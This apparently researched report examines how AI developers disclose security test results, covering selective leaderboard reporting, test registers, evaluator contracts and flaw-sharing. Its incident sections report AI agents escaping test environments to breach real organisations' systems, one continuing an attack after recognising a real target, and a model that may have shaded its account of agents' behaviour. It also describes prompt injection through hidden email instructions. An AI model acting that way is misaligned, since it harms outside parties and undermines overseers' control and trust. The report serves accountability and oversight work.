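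A company can also leave out the beginning of its record. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) analyses a seller with a trading record and a buyer who doesn't know how long that record is. The seller can cut off the early part of a long record with many low returns and pretend that the record is short. A developer could similarly present the tests since its last repair as the only ones it had run.

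### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI comes from capability rankings rather than security tests. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two models' anonymous answers, and the votes produce a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model there before releasing one. They counted 27 from Meta on the main leaderboard in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories.

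To see how much a company could gain from luck, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that can see both scores and publish only one will publish the higher one.

Many of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. Cohere began the investigation after suspecting that the site was showing one of its models to users too rarely. The researchers acknowledge this interest, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on it. The simulated gains are less reliable, because a summary in the paper gives the benefit of testing ten versions as about 100 points, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions.

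Arena, the operator, disputed the size of the effect. It said that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and that its own analysis found a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also said that the bias disappears as new users vote on the released model, and that it publishes scores only for models the public can use. Finally, it noted that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores did not really differ. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that picks the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of random difference. Even an 11-point bias could move a model up a place or two when a 17-point gap spanned four other models.

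The operator has a better answer on fairness between companies. It says its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It also sees a benefit in helping developers find their best model. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best of 27 gives customers a better product, although luck also raises the chosen version's score.

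Fresh votes can correct the winning model's score, but they don't reveal how the others scored. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply didn't address this point. Withdrawn scores would help the public judge how well a company builds models, but they remained private. Under its *Leaderboard Policy* (September 2025), LMArena marks a pre-tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It still sends results for unreleased models only to their developers.

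Without the number of private attempts, outsiders can't properly correct a published score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculate how many hidden versions a company could have tested before its published lead lost statistical support. The answer depends on how similar the versions are, because near-copies tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so they give a company fewer chances to get lucky. In their illustrations, 27 related versions inflate the best score as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would. They also found that, of 394 claims that one model beat the next-ranked one on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, all but three lacked statistical support even if each company had tested only one version. Publishing the number of private attempts would therefore leave many rankings as uncertain as before,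 though it would show which of the larger leads to trust.

### Liability, reputation and release dates

The risk of lawsuits gives developers another reason to keep bad results quiet, or not to write them down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A developer that has a jailbreak report on file can't easily claim in court that it didn't know about the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that developers have a perverse incentive to leave such reports unacknowledged. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they mention that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from frontier AI, and retreated from that position after public criticism. This shows concern about lawsuits, but it doesn't show that OpenAI or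 anyone else has discarded a test result because of that concern.

Records can also protect a company. If a developer finds a flaw on Monday and repairs it by Friday, its records are evidence that it took care. Without them, it has to rely on its employees' memories. Records pose the greatest risk to a company that finds a flaw and decides not to fix it, which is also when the public gains most from them.

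Making companies pay damages for hiding results may not increase disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a 2017 model by Dye in which higher damages for non-disclosure lead to less disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation if the seller has hidden bad news become less cautious and pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more attractive to the seller. It also describes a later model by Schantl and Wagenhofer, in which concealment also damages the seller's reputation, and companies reveal good news and very bad news but hide anything in between. Neither model is about AI, and a person harmed by a jailbreak may never have bought anything from the developer. Still, both suggest that lawmakers shouldn't assume a bigger penalty will lead companies to publish more results.

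Publishing unfavourable results can damage a developer's reputation even if nobody sues. If three developers have similar weaknesses and only one publishes them, journalists will write about that one, and customers who don't suspect the other two of having similar weaknesses may switch to them. Each developer might be willing to publish if all three had to, but still refuse to go first.

Pressure to release makes developers less likely to publish unfavourable results. Singh and colleagues describe how Google's Gemini reached the top of Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o overtook it on 20 November, and a new Gemini retook first place the next day. Suppose a developer in such a contest finds a new jailbreak two days before launch. It can postpone the launch, publish the unfavourable result with the model, or leave the test out of the system card and plan to return to it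 later. Developers' own employees are best placed to know how often tests are left out in this way, but no study seems to have measured it.

Bad results may also stay private because a contract lets the developer block an outside evaluator's report, or because a government holds them back, as happened with a NIST red-teaming study. Some results go unpublished simply because the test turned out to be badly designed or nobody found time to write a report.

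### A count of Chinese developers' results

According to the Indian Express, the California research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. It found a published safety result for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine (1.1 per cent) had one available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

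SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a named model and a subject such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It didn't count general statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety. It also didn't apply a flagship model's result to other sizes and versions of the same model, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Of the 857 releases, 741 were product models and 116 were research models.

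Under these rules, the percentage depends on how a company names its products. Suppose two developers each publish one thorough test of their main model, but one has released only that model and the other has released it in ten sizes. The first has results for 100 per cent of its releases and the second for 10 per cent. SemiAnalysis itself warned against using these percentages to rank companies by safety.

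The count measures publication, and some of the developers that published nothing had certainly tested their models or let others test them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, which released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. CAICT found serious safety and security risks but anonymised most of the results, so customers can't match those results to products. As in Dye's model, outsiders know that some results exist but not which companies are withholding them.

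The figure of 3.6 per cent can't show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones, because the report gave no comparable figures for US developers. Leading American companies have published system cards for some major models, but they also release smaller and older versions, so the same strict rules might produce a low percentage for them too. According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyber attacks, biology and loss of control, a finding that allows a more direct comparison with the best American practice.

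### What a test register would record

A full test history would include every security test of a system, including failed, repeated and abandoned ones. Developers could make the history more credible by entering each test in a register before running it. Anyone reading a published score could then see whether the developer had run other tests.

| What the developer enters | When | What it guards against |
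|---|---|---|
| Model version and the safeguards switched on | Before the test | Testing a better-protected version than customers get |
| Type of test, number of attempts and rule for counting success | Before the test | Changing the rule after seeing the result |
| Every run, with a reason for any that stopped early | During the test | Reporting the best of ten |
| Score for each run | After the test | Silence about a bad result |
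| Repairs and repeat tests | After the test | Claiming a repair that nobody checked |

Singh and colleagues propose something close to full test histories for Chatbot Arena. They want the operator to permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. They accept that developers have good reasons to test unreleased models anonymously, but they object to letting a company withdraw the scores it doesn't like.

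Medicine has more than twenty years' experience with such registers. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients, and a US law of 2007 required many trials to report their results on a public website. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only two of the 25 published later, after registration had begun. Researchers who have to name their main outcome in advance can't pick whichever of a dozen outcomes looks good. Registration may not explain the whole change, since better standard care also makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

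A duty to report has worked less well than the duty to register. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked about 4,200 trials that were due to report under the US law. About 41 per cent had reported within the one-year deadline and 64 per cent had reported at all. But because the trials were registered, outsiders could calculate those percentages and name the organisations responsible, which nobody can do for AI security tests.

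Registering every test would be harder for AI developers than for those who run clinical trials. A large clinical trial takes years, while an engineer can run a jailbreak test in a few hours and repeat it the same day on a slightly different model. A register of every attempt would be enormous and mostly useless to readers. A better rule would require entries only for tests that a developer uses to decide on a release or wants to mention in public. The developer would have to decide which tests those were before seeing the scores. Otherwise, it could call every failure an informal experiment.

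### The costs of publishing everything

A public register would reveal a company's plans. An entry for a test of whether an unreleased model can operate laboratory equipment would show competitors what the company is building. The register's operator could withhold entries until the model is released, but entries for abandoned models might then never appear.

Readers could also misunderstand early failures. Suppose a developer tests a half-finished model in March and 60 per cent of attacks succeed. After five rounds of repairs, the rate at release in September is 3 per cent. Another developer tests only once, in September, and gets 8 per cent. The first developer has the safer product and the better process, but its register contains a 60 per cent result for journalists and lawyers to find. Listing the version and date beside each score would help careful readers more than hurried ones.

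Some companies might respond to a register of tests by testing less. In the market where half of companies have a result, a company that tests in private can publish a score above 0.41 and hide anything lower. Before seeing its result, it can expect buyers to value it at about 0.59 on average, compared with 0.41 if it doesn't test. If everyone can see which companies have tested, the expected value is 0.5 either way, and the company still has to pay for the test. These figures leave out the main benefit of testing, which is that the company can fix what it finds. But privacy is part of the reason to buy a test for a company that mostly wants something to advertise. A register would therefore work best where a law or a large customer requires the test.

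Attackers could also learn from the history which types of attack had nearly worked, even if it left out the exact prompts.

### How Anthropic found three breaches in its own logs

Even a register of every test score can omit a serious failure, as Anthropic found in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this led Anthropic to start reviewing its own cyber tests two days later. It checked the transcripts of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had got into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

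The tests were meant to run in sealed environments, and Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped run the tests, had left the internet connection open. The most serious incident exposed several hundred rows of one organisation's data. In another, 15 real systems ran harmful software that Claude had published.

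Anthropic would have had little chance of finding the breaches if it had deleted the transcripts and kept only the scores. It reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion. But the earliest incident dated from April, so some of the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs as the tests ran would have revealed the problem sooner.

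Routine spot checks would probably have missed it, because it occurred in only six of 141,006 runs. An auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read more than 15,000 for an even chance. The review succeeded because OpenAI had published a failure of its own, so Anthropic knew what to look for. The disclosure models leave out this benefit of publishing bad news, which goes to other developers and the people their tests might harm rather than to the company that publishes.

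Anthropic's account is still a company's description of its own mistake. Anthropic argues that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. It points out that the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real. But another model continued its attack after identifying a real system, and Anthropic itself warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The company promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing an independent review with METR, an AI evaluation organisation, that would include access to all the transcripts. It withheld the others for the time being to protect the affected organisations, which is a good reason not to put complete logs on a public register.

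### Sealed records

A middle option between publishing everything and trusting the developer is for a company to seal its records and let a reviewer open them later. The company would store each test record itself and give an outside body a digital fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the record's contents. The code doesn't reveal what the record contains, but it will no longer match if anyone changes even a single digit in the record. A reviewer can therefore confirm that the score in the file is the one the company had recorded when it submitted the fingerprint.

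Fingerprints alone wouldn't stop a company from leaving out a bad run. To make gaps visible, the company would have to register each test before it started, number the entries and include each entry's fingerprint in the next one. A reviewer who found entries 41 and 43 would ask for number 42. If the company removed entry 42 and renumbered the rest, the later fingerprints wouldn't match.

MLCommons already does part of this for its Jailbreak Benchmark. Maple and colleagues keep the underlying evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to examine. Their records cover the benchmark's official tests but not the private tests a developer runs before or after them.

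The public could learn from the records even while they stayed sealed. Suppose a developer publishes a 14 per cent attack success rate, and the outside body confirms that this was the lowest of ten runs of 100 attempts on the same model. A reader who knows the statistics could estimate a true rate of about 20 per cent, because luck probably lowered the published score by about six points. If the developer publishes no score, customers can still see from the ten entries that it has results, ask for them, and draw their own conclusions if it refuses. The developer does not have to reveal an attack or describe an unreleased product in either case.

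A reviewer could open the sealed records before a major release, after a serious incident or at random, and publish a short statement on whether the company's public claims matched them. Sealing the records would not remove the fear of liability, because a court might still order the company to produce them. Lawmakers could reduce that fear by specifying that a registered failure is not in itself evidence of negligence, while leaving companies liable for failures they knew about and ignored.

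A developer could still hide a test by not registering it. Reviewers could compare the registered tests with the company's computing bills, or with the logs of a testing partner such as Irregular. That should expose a large hidden test, but an afternoon of informal probing by one employee would be hard to distinguish from ordinary use of the model.

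## What may outside evaluators publish about a developer they have tested?

A reviewer with access to a developer's confidential records can publish only what the contract allows. FAR.AI could rank four hosted models without asking permission because anyone can use those models. But outsiders can't examine a company's unreleased models or internal monitoring unless the company gives them access, and it usually sets terms for publication in return.

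A developer can also influence an evaluator because it may become a paying client, offer one of the evaluator's staff a job, or refuse the next test. Turning down payment removes only part of this influence. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, but it could do much less without the model access and free usage that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have given it.

### Four levels of disclosure

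*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of public disclosure for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee, usually while working in the developer's offices. The paper assumes that the developer always receives the full findings.

| What the evaluator publishes | What the public gets | What it costs the developer |
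|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No sign that a review took place | Staff time, and some risk that a court demands the findings |
| A statement that a review took place | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | Little more, and some readers may mistake the statement for a pass |
| A summary | Scope, main findings, limits on access and recommendations | Possible bad publicity and lawsuits |
| A detailed report | The methods and evidence as well, so that readers can judge the conclusions | A greater risk of exposing weaknesses or trade secrets, and longer arguments about what to remove |

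Charnock and colleagues give an example of the legal risk: a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They still recommend detailed public reports at least every three months.

### Editorial control, redaction rights and exit clauses

An evaluator with editorial control decides what its report says, including the conclusions. A redaction right lets the developer remove parts of the text before publication. An exit clause lets the developer stop the evaluator from publishing any findings, often after the developer has seen them. The public then learns only the purpose and dates of the review.

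Redaction can make an accurate report misleading. Suppose an evaluator reports the library assistant's two failure rates, 4 per cent overall and 20 per cent for crime novels. If the company removes the second figure as commercially sensitive, the report is still accurate, but a reader of crime novels will underestimate how often the assistant fails on them. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to state whether any redactions matter to their conclusions, which would at least warn that reader.

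An exit clause would let the company remove both figures. The public would learn only that someone had examined the assistant's safeguards between, say, 3 and 14 March. A company that had agreed from the start to publish no findings would produce the same notice.

Suppose ten developers agree to a full report with an exit clause that lets them switch to a notice, and ten others agree only to a notice. Four developers in each group have serious weaknesses, and the four with an exit clause use it. The public sees 14 notices and six full reports, none of which shows a serious weakness. Eight of the notices are for developers with serious weaknesses, but readers can't tell which eight. If notices had to record the use of an exit clause, readers would know which four developers to ask about.

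### The terms METR and Redwood accepted

The contracts behind METR's published work in 2026 vary widely. In March, METR described a pilot in which one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's Frontier Risk Report in May included those findings and drew on a questionnaire that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had answered.

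*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees wrote it with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's own account of the risk that its models act against its wishes.

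| Assessment | What the developer could remove | Were omissions marked? | Main limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at Anthropic | Sensitive information | Not one by one in the Frontier Risk Report, which repeats the findings | One person, three weeks, some of the monitoring systems |
| Frontier Risk Report | The four developers had no right to approve the report | It says that some context is missing but doesn't mark each gap | METR had worked inside only one of the four companies |
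| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Any non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms | Yes, where the parties could agree on wording, with a summary statement at the top | No direct access to OpenAI's data systems or to the main model involved |
| METR's October review for Anthropic | Anything, including the whole review | Anthropic removed nothing | The evaluators saw only Anthropic's internal risk report |

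The OpenAI investigation shows how a developer can keep a subject out of a report without redacting anything. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions and excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how good its own investigation was and what it planned to repair. OpenAI agreed to let the evaluators describe these limits, so readers can see that the report doesn't clear OpenAI's safeguards.

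OpenAI marked at least one redaction in the text, about how it had trained and used the main model. Its feedback also led Wijk and colleagues to change the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Such feedback can make a report more accurate, but it can also soften it, and readers can't tell which happened from a statement about redactions.

The evaluators got more access because they could ask for it. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 from a broader search, some of them duplicates, and allowed a planned two-day visit to last six. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they ended up with slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. If they had published after two days, they would have done so under the same terms but with much weaker evidence.

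The evaluators had millions of words to read in six days, so they had little choice but to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably, and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. The case shows that an evaluator that is free to publish its conclusions may still depend on the developer's product to reach them.

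The October review had the strictest written terms, but Anthropic didn't invoke them. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and altered none of their conclusions. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because the public might never have heard of a review that Anthropic blocked. Evaluators who know that a company can block their work may also write more cautiously from the start.

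### A report without most of its evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, had the heaviest redactions. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, rather than whether anyone can bypass its safeguards, but METR published it under the same kind of contract. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing.

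METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR used a table to show which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The missing material includes the analysis of what might slow the acceleration of AI R&D, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

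A developer with a broad right to redact doesn't always suppress awkward conclusions. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. In a companion piece under the same terms, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

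Removing evidence makes the conclusion hard to check. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Another expert might have read it differently, so readers lost more by not seeing it than they would have if it had all pointed one way.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted this drawback in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and so increase the risks that worry METR. He also called the information commercially sensitive. Both reasons could be genuine, but only METR and Anthropic can judge which one explains a particular gap.

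### New terms for embedded teams

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators permanently and proposed limits on redaction. According to Charnock and colleagues, a developer could remove material that is legally privileged, confidential to someone else, or sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made a matching commitment to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

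Despite their promises, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in negotiations on 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

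Anthropic announced its terms for the outside evaluator METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices. It can insist on redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

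Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic fears leaks about its models' design because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

The new contract is better for the public than one that would let Anthropic remove anything non-public. How much better depends on what counts as commercially sensitive. If Amodei's list is read broadly, Anthropic could have made most of the November redactions under the new contract too. METR's right to complain in public therefore matters because it makes excessive redactions embarrassing.

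Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is reasonable to check such a review for dangerous details, but a right of approval also lets Anthropic block the review's conclusions. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards, which gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy Anthropic.

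This arrangement falls short of the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for embedded assessments. Under these conditions, evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties with the developer and payments that depend on the result. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, also requires enough technical access to do the evaluation. They note that two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

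The rule about commercial ties may be a problem for Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Faculty could still do honest work, but a harsh report would criticise a major partner of its owner.

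The six-person METR team did not appear to have published a report by December 2026. According to McCandlish, the November assessment began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so it doesn't count as one. Outsiders cannot yet tell how narrow the new redactions are in practice. OpenAI had not presented a plan for its own embedded evaluators by mid-October.

### Would developers refuse quarterly reports?

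The quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues propose would also list any recommendations the developer hadn't yet followed. The developer would publish a response explaining what it planned to do. A fixed timetable would stop a developer from inviting evaluators only when it expects good news.

Developers worried about bad publicity and lawsuits can refuse an audit unless a statute requires one. Charnock and colleagues concede that detailed reports may make companies less willing to take part.

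So far, companies have resisted publishing evidence more than conclusions. Four developers let METR publish the Frontier Risk Report without needing their approval. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's embedded team. In the November assessment, it left in the awkward conclusions but removed much of the evidence for them. However, these companies agreed to take part, and they may be more open than those that didn't.

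Suppose five developers would accept a report if an exit clause let them block its publication, but only three would accept one without that clause. If the two that drop out are the ones with serious weaknesses, the public loses very little. Those two would have blocked their reports anyway, so the public gets three good reports under either rule. But the two developers also lose the evaluators' advice, and their weaknesses may go unrepaired, which could be a serious loss. After METR's pilot found a gap in Anthropic's monitoring, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

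Evaluators could avoid some of this loss by offering private reviews to companies that refuse public ones, if the companies agree not to advertise them as independent assessments. MLCommons does much the same with its practice tests. Few organisations can do this work, so an evaluator would still have to decide whether a private review was worth its time.

The shortage of evaluators may be a bigger obstacle to quarterly reports than the developers' reluctance. Embedding six people at each of four developers would require 24 people, who would produce 16 detailed reports a year. The timetable looks possible, since Wijk and colleagues published four weeks after agreeing the terms of their investigation. But that investigation covered a single incident, and arguments over redactions could take longer when a report covers a whole company.

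A contract could set a publication date and list the minimum contents that the developer may not remove: the scope of the testing, any access the developer refused, the main conclusions, and whether any redactions affect those conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted most of these items in one agreement or another, so the threat that a developer will refuse isn't a strong reason to leave them out. The two sides could still negotiate over the supporting evidence. If they hadn't agreed by the deadline, the evaluator would publish the report on time and mark the disputed passages as missing.

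## What do partners, business customers and ordinary users get to see?

Evaluators such as METR see a developer's internal evidence under contracts that allow it. Most other people see much less. Some rival developers exchange jailbreaks in confidence, and business customers can request security documents. Ordinary users have to rely on system cards, launch announcements and whatever outside testers publish.

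### How rival developers share flaws

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about dangerous flaws. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) can share weaknesses in models and safeguards, including jailbreaks, and information about attackers and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

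Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange this information confidentially and may use it only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, designing tests and training a model to close a known gap. If Anthropic shares a jailbreak that also works on Google's models, Google can use the exact prompts to build and test a filter. The nine uses don't include warning customers or the public. The full agreement may cover such warnings, but it isn't public. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that outsiders therefore can't examine whether or how the agreement will be enforced.

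Outsiders also cannot tell how much the Frontier Model Forum's members use its information-sharing arrangement. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. In May, the Forum added that this sharing had led to concrete improvements. Neither update gives the number of flaws shared or the time members took to fix them.

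### Who benefits from the agreement

The best reason for a private channel is that it lets rivals start fixing a shared flaw before criminals learn about it. The same commenter suggested that a company's lawyers and press officers might let it share sensitive research with rivals even if they wouldn't let it publish that research.

Companies may share less if they fear that sharing will lead to penalties or lawsuits. The Forum therefore argues that taking part in information sharing shouldn't trigger a legal duty to report an incident. Private talks between competitors also carry some risk, because antitrust law limits what they may tell each other. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export-control law.

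The agreement doesn't directly help companies outside the Forum. One of these is SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest of four models to jailbreak in FAR.AI's July test. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, but Meserole still listed the same six members in June. A small company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would come much later. If Google learned through the Forum of a flaw in one of its open-weight models, it could fix the next version without telling people who run the old one.

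Members may also all want to keep a shared flaw secret. A company that announces a jailbreak affecting all six embarrasses itself and five partners whose cooperation it needs. Nobody has shown that members have kept a flaw secret for this reason, but so little is published that outsiders couldn't easily find out. The Forum could publish totals like those that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want from their proposed clearing house. These wouldn't help an attacker, and the Forum could base its severity levels on the draft scale for jailbreaks that Ferreira (2026) describes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

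In August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 organisations led by NVIDIA proposed a broader channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), for confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the draft provides for timely notice to affected organisations and bars any single vendor from controlling the findings. It also includes plans to publish reusable tests and defensive advice, which would help companies that don't belong to the exchange. Near misses are worth including because an AI agent's failed attempt to get past a restriction rarely makes the news, yet a similar agent at another company might succeed.

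### What a business customer can get

Businesses that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, which is an independent accountant's report on the seller's controls over its systems and data. Sellers normally share it under an NDA because it describes those controls in detail. Customers may also get a summary of a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into the seller's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic run trust portals where customers can find or request such documents.

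Documents such as SOC 2 reports help a customer decide whether to trust the developer with its data. They generally don't show how often the model follows instructions hidden in an email, a form of prompt injection, because that depends on the model's behaviour rather than on who can access the developer's servers.

A business customer also changes the risk by connecting the model to its own tools and data. Suppose the library lets its assistant read incoming email, look up borrowing records and send replies. An instruction hidden in a stranger's email could then make the assistant send someone's borrowing history to that stranger. The same weakness might have done little harm when the assistant could only discuss books.

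OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 show why the library should ask separately about hidden instructions. In an August update to the system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. It failed on 3.77 per cent of attacks placed in material the model was reading, such as emails, web pages and uploaded files. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that these percentages come from OpenAI's test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in real use.

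Still, the library could use the figure for planning. If it expects 20 hostile emails a year and each has a 3.77 per cent chance of working, it should expect about 0.75 successful attacks a year. If a librarian approves every reply containing personal data and catches nine out of ten bad ones, the expected number falls to about 0.08. The library can add this check without waiting for OpenAI to change the model.

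To do this properly, the library would need the results for each route of attack, along with which tools the model had and which safeguards were on during the test. It would also need to hear when the developer changes the model. Under an NDA, the developer could add some of the actual attacks for the library to try on its own set-up, but the NDA shouldn't stop the library from telling readers to take precautions. A large bank can probably negotiate for all this more easily than a small library. Some of the biggest partners, such as Amazon and Microsoft, also own shares in the developers whose models they offer.

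Someone who downloads an open-weight model may have no contract with its developer. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, said people who host such a model themselves need to know that it behaves reasonably by default, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. For these users, public test results replace the documents a paying customer might request.

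### What a system card shows

Each developer chooses the tests in its own system cards, so a lower rate in one company's card doesn't show that its model is safer than another's. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has outside experts grade developers on risk assessment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in the institute's summer 2026 index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got C+, meaning their tests were of uneven quality and had little outside input. SpaceXAI got D−.

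OpenAI's system cards are detailed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers fixed jailbreak prompts, jailbreaks spread over several messages, and prompt injection. Testing jailbreaks over several messages matters because Cisco found that they can succeed far more often than single-message attacks. The card also includes outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, but these appear in the chapters on alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) and on how well people can monitor the model, and they don't confirm the rates in the chapter on jailbreaks and prompt injection.

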